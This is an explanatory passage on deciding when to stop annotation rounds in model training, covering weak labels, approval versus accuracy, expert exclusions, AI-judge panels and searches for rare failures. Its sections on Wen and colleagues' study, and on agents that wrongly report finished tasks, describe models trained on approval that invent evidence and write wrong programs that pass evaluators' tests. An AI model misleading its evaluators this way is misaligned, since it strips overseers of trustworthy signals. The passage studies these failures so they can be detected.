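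The company can test this on a small scale by training one copy of the model on $100 of new rater labels and another on $100 of specialist labels, then comparing them on a gold set that the specialists labelled. If only the copy trained on specialist labels improves, the plateau came from the labels. If neither improves, the model or its inputs may be at fault, though $100 may also buy too few labels to show a gain.

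### What simulated annotators leave out

The weak labels in these studies came from small models, which are a poor stand-in for uncertain people, partly because they first learned each task from correct labels. Mallen and Belrose used 8,000 such labels, more than the largest budget in their table would cover. For questions that no expert can answer reliably, nobody could train a small model this way, and human annotators would not have had such training either.

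The teachers' labels also carried more information than human labels usually do. In most of their experiments, Burns and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of its final answers. Those probabilities were usually well calibrated, so answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. People normally give a single choice, and the freelancers in the Upwork study seldom used the option to skip a text. Asking people how sure they are might recover some of the missing information. But even with well-calibrated teachers, keeping only the most confident labels helped only when label accuracy was very low, around 60%, and stopped helping at 70–80%.

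Another option is to label only what people are sure of and hope that the model generalizes to harder cases. Burns and colleagues tried this by training models on correct labels for easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models generalized better on language tasks.

Perhaps the most serious difference is that human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to copy. The students in these studies had little practice at predicting small models' errors, and the larger students copied fewer of them. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes human misconceptions. To test the effect of easily copied errors, Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's answer into each question. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to practically zero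 with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence method. This is an extreme case, since people's errors would be somewhat harder to copy, but it suggests that the results with simulated teachers may be too optimistic.

People also change as they work. They get tired, learn from colleagues, follow suggestions on the screen and can spend longer on a hard case. A trained teacher model gives the same answer every time. The accuracy and price of a person's labels therefore vary, and a team might improve the labels by allowing more time rather than hiring an expert. Burns and colleagues proposed checking their results with human teachers who are weaker than the model, such as eight-year-olds.

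Mallen and Belrose could always buy a correct label for a dollar. But when judging two long legal analyses or a large program, even the best available expert may be unsure, and may make the same mistake as the raters. Switching to that expert's labels would then cost more without improving the model.

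## What can justify stopping when correct answers are not known?

When even the best available expert may be wrong, a team has no gold set. It can still track how stable the model's predictions are, how many labels reviewers correct and how often annotators approve of the outputs. All of these measures can look good while the reviewers' and annotators' judgments are wrong.

Suppose annotators mark a model's answers about long contracts as right or wrong. The approval rate depends on the annotators as well as the model:

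approval = accuracy × share of right answers approved + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers approved

If half of a model's answers are right, and annotators approve 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, they approve 55% of all answers. If approval rises to 67.5% after another round, the model may now be right 92% of the time, with annotators approving right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Or it may still be right half the time, with annotators approving 65% of its wrong answers. The number of corrections would fall by the same amount in both cases, so the team could not tell which had happened without knowing some of the correct answers.

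### Can training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks whose correct answers were known to them but not to their evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers got the correct answers to the questions from readers with no time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 tests each.

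The question-answering model was trained with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests they wrote themselves. The table compares the models' results on 250 questions per task before and after training.

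| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before.

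Training had made the models' errors harder for evaluators to catch. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. When answering questions, it invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing and contradicted itself less often. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model was correct more often and its mistakes misled people far less.

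### Why the result is disputed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the training setup caused much of the effect. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In about 86–88% of cases, the policy received too short an extract to work out the answer. When they reran the original setup, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

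Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the task-specific experiment. For programming, they found that the setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the training.

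Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that shortened inputs are common in practice and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

That defence is reasonable for the reward model, because annotators who can't check an answer are in much the same position. It is weaker for the policy, because most developers would give the policy the whole document. Without it, the policy may be unable to find the right answer, and can then raise its reward only by being more persuasive. The original experiment is therefore good evidence that approval can rise without correctness, but poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. A team should check that its annotators, reward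 model and policy all receive the material the answer depends on.

### A trial with answers that only experts know

A team can run a similar experiment on its own annotation process. It picks tasks that resemble the real ones but whose answers experts already know, and hides those answers from the annotators and everyone who trains the model. It then runs several annotation cycles with its usual instructions, time limits and stopping criterion. When the criterion is met, the team compares every cycle's labels and outputs with the hidden answers.

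In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried an early version of this design with exam questions and timed questions about long stories. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered more accurately than either the assistant alone or unaided people. The trial tested a way of helping annotators, but the same hidden answers can also test a rule for stopping. The experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation used hidden answers too, with small models in place of the annotators.

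The decision depends on how approval and accuracy move together over the last few rounds:

| Approval by annotators | Accuracy on hidden answers | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat and high enough | Stopping |
| Flat | Still rising | Continuing, with a stricter stopping criterion |
| Flat | Flat but too low | Changing the labels or the model |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Changing how annotators judge |

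The team should also track the share of wrong outputs that annotators approve, since this is the most direct measure of the problem. It needs enough wrong outputs to estimate that share precisely. With 100, the margin of error is up to ten percentage points either way, so the team would be able to detect a rise like the 24 points in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but not a rise of five.

Experts don't know the answers to the real tasks, and mistakes there may be harder to spot. A team can test how much this matters by repeating the trial with less time or less experienced annotators. If they approve many more wrong outputs as the task gets harder for them, the result is unlikely to carry over to the real work. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' ability, so their study doesn't show how quickly judgement gets worse. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues shows that the length of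 an extract can change the result, so a team should repeat the trial after any major change to its training setup.

Mistakes that the team plants are a poor substitute for natural ones in sentinel items. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It recognised flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the natural mistakes of Wen's own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cautions that such a failure shows only that the detector didn't transfer from one task to the other, and the model may still represent its errors internally.

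The same paper points to a check that takes less work, because annotators can often verify parts of an answer even when they can't judge the whole. An answer can look well sourced but cite works that don't exist, which becomes clear only when someone looks them up. An annotator who can't judge a legal argument can still confirm that the cases it cites are real. If approval rises while the share of genuine citations falls, the team has found a fault in its oversight signal. Genuine citations don't show that the argument is sound, so this check can justify changing the method but not stopping.

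### Experts who can only rule an answer out

Some questions cross several specialities, so no expert can name the right answer. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but be sure that the cause is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from exclusions like this.

Suppose each question has K options, and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If the model is right, it always avoids the excluded option. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(K − 1). Let W be the share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option. Then

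accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)(1 − W)

With four options and W = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, or 70%. A model that guesses at random would have W = 0.75 and an estimated accuracy of 25%.

The formula depends on how the team chooses the excluded option. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and otherwise always picks the most tempting wrong answer. If experts always ruled out an absurd option, the model would never pick it, and its estimated accuracy would be 100%. If they always ruled out the most tempting wrong answer, the estimate would be 10%. The team therefore has to pick an option at random and ask the specialist responsible for it whether it is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the team has an ordinary label; otherwise, it has an exclusion.

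Exclusions carry less information than full answers. To match the precision of one ordinary label, a team needs

1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

exclusions. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71. A thousand exclusions on the four-option task would give a margin of about 5.6 points either way, compared with 2.8 points for a thousand ordinary labels.

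The researchers tested the formula on standard exams for language models, mostly with a small model, GPT-5-nano. The table compares estimates averaged over three runs with the accuracy calculated from all the known answers. The combined estimate gives more weight to the more precise kind of label.

| Test | All known answers | Exclusions only, in larger numbers | Ordinary labels and exclusions combined |
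|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |

Estimates from exclusions alone came within about two to four points of the reference. GPQA is a small test, so its reference figure is uncertain. On a dataset of company reports from 16 industries, the estimate from exclusions had a standard deviation of 16 points within a single run, which makes it nearly useless.

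The researchers also used exclusions to guide an automated search for better ways to organise calls to a language model. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three tests. The researchers tried two versions of the score and reported the better one, so the reported gain is somewhat larger than a team should expect.

No specialist took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the exclusions from the known answers, so every exclusion was correct. Real specialists will sometimes rule out the right answer. If they do so 10% of the time when the right option comes up, a perfect model on a four-option task would appear to be about 90% accurate. An error that the model and the specialist share is worse because it can hide the model's mistake. If both wrongly rule out a heart condition, the model gets credit for avoiding the right answer.

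Exclusions are better for estimating the level of accuracy than for detecting small gains. Detecting a one-point gain can take about 4,700 ordinary labels, and would take at least three times as many with exclusions on four options. A team could justify stopping if the estimate's whole margin of error lay above the accuracy it needs. If the estimate is well below that accuracy while approval has levelled off, annotators are probably accepting wrong answers, and more labels of the same kind won't help. A rise of a few points in the estimate between rounds is too uncertain a basis for deciding whether to continue.

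The method also needs at least three options. With only two replies, ruling one out means picking the other as better, so the method adds no information to the paired comparisons used to train most reward models.

### Does help from another model raise accuracy or only confidence?

A team can also try to make its annotators more accurate by giving them a model's critique, a set of test cases or a debate between two models. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story that the human judge could not read. Judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in that research had several sources of information, unlike the reward models that Wen and colleagues later trained.

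Cen and colleagues report that dividing the work differently, with people criticising video captions instead of editing them by hand, improved accuracy and saved effort. But people still had to find the errors, so the result provides little evidence about whether this approach helps with errors they can't find.

Researchers have tested most forms of assistance only on ordinary mistakes. Wen and colleagues note that few studies before theirs included subtle, misleading errors. Annotators most need help with these errors after a model has been trained for several rounds on their approval. An assistant trained on the same approval may also be convincing when it is wrong.

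Evaluators' confidence is a poor guide to whether help is working. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, the model's argument served as help by giving evaluators a reason to choose one answer. After the model's training, evaluators more often approved wrong answers with complete confidence. When they approved wrong programs, their confidence was mostly 75%, perhaps because they knew how hard the problems were.

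A team can measure how much an assistant helps annotators by using tasks with hidden answers and comparing the accuracy of annotators alone, the assistant alone, and annotators with the assistant. Suppose annotators alone are right on 65% of items and the assistant alone on 80%.

| With help, annotators | Accept the assistant's right answers | Reject its wrong ones | Are right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
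| Mostly defer | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Check the advice | 95% | 60% | 88% |

Both groups do much better than annotators alone, but the deferring group does no better than the assistant, so the team could save money by using the assistant's answers directly. Only the other group's improvement would justify trusting people to supervise the model.

If the help passes this test, the team can use it to decide whether to stop. Annotators relabel a random sample of earlier items with the assistant. If few labels change, the original ones were probably close to the best this group can do, which supports stopping. If many change, and such changes were usually corrections in the hidden-answer trial, another round with help is worthwhile. If help raises confidence but not accuracy, the team should drop it or find a different kind.

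### Does agreement among AI judges help?

Human labels are expensive, so many teams ask several AI models to judge the same output and take a vote. As with human raters, a vote helps less if the judges make the same mistakes. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 recorded attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on computers and phones. Three people had labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements.

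The best judge was right 89.7% of the time. The strongest judges tended to err on the same attempts, so a majority vote of three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge. Two-thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks accepted as successes. Running the same judge again changed 6–9% of verdicts but did not make the judge more reliable.

The judges saw the last few screenshots but relied more on the agent's written account. Showing them different screenshots changed 5–7% of verdicts, while removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7%. If an agent wrongly reports that it has finished, several judges can therefore make the same mistake.

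At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the attempts. This is weak evidence that the judges are accurate, because one judge that labeled every attempt a success and another that labeled every attempt a failure would together reach 100%. A team still has to know which judge to believe on each attempt, and it can't learn that from the vote.

Other studies measure how much shared error weakens a vote. If r is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the number of independent judges that would give about the same amount of information is

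n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their judgments was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on almost every such item. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

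Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Some of the judges' errors may therefore be defensible readings of sentences that people disagree about, but this doesn't explain why so many judges picked the same minority reading.

Newer and more accurate judges may share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges on pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models:

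| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth how many independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models with the five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges came from different companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent, but the three frontier judges were still slightly more accurate on their own, so greater independence doesn't guarantee a better vote. On a set of safety comparisons, the three judges averaged 71% accuracy individually, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

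Shared errors can also make a small change between annotation cycles look more certain than it is. If ten judges compare two policies on 100 prompts, they produce 1,000 votes but only 100 separate tests of the policies. In one set of simulated comparisons, treating every vote as independent gave a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when counting each prompt once. A team that treats votes as independent may therefore keep paying for annotation rounds that don't improve the model.

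A team can't calculate any of these correlations from votes alone, because it has to know which verdicts are wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend a small set of trusted examples, and used 100 in some of their tests. A team without trusted answers on its real task would have to measure the judges on a similar task and hope that they share errors to the same degree on the real one.

Agreement among AI judges therefore can't justify stopping by itself. It can support stopping only if experts also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts and find few errors. Disagreement is more useful because it identifies cases that people should review. If the judges keep producing disagreements that people can resolve, that is a reason to continue. If experts find that unanimous verdicts are often wrong in the same way, the team has to change what the judges see or how it instructs them.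 For computer tasks, this might mean asking a judge to confirm the final state of the machine before it reads the agent's account of what it did, though Sun and colleagues have not tested this.

### Why rare severe failures need a separate search

All four methods mainly measure average accuracy. Suppose one in every 10,000 programs a coding model writes would delete a user's files. Fixing this fault would raise average accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which no trial or panel described above could detect. To be 95% confident from a random sample that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 programs and find no such failure.

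In a targeted search, reviewers look where failure is most likely. Suppose only 1% of programs can modify a user's files, and all the dangerous programs are in that group. If one program in 10,000 is dangerous overall, then one in 100 is dangerous within the group. Examining about 300 random programs from the group would therefore give the same assurance as examining 30,000 drawn from all programs, provided that the team has identified the group correctly. Reviewers could run each of the 300 in an isolated copy of a computer to see what it does.

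Harder cases can also reveal weaknesses in the judge that its overall accuracy hides. *OSReward* includes a hard subset of 284 attempts, mostly ones on which human annotators had disagreed. The best AI judge's accuracy fell from 89.7% on the full set to 69.7% on this subset, where the average judge was right only 52% of the time. About 70% of the hard attempts were failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have done about as well as the best one.

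People can also search for failures by trying to provoke them, as is done with adversarial examples. The results should stay out of the accuracy estimate because the searchers deliberately choose unusual inputs. Finding nothing doesn't give a failure rate either, since the outcome depends on the searchers' skill and time. But one confirmed case of deleted files is enough to reject a decision to stop, even if approval, accuracy and agreement have all been flat for several rounds. Another random batch of labels would probably contain no example of the fault, so the next round should concentrate on programs that modify files.
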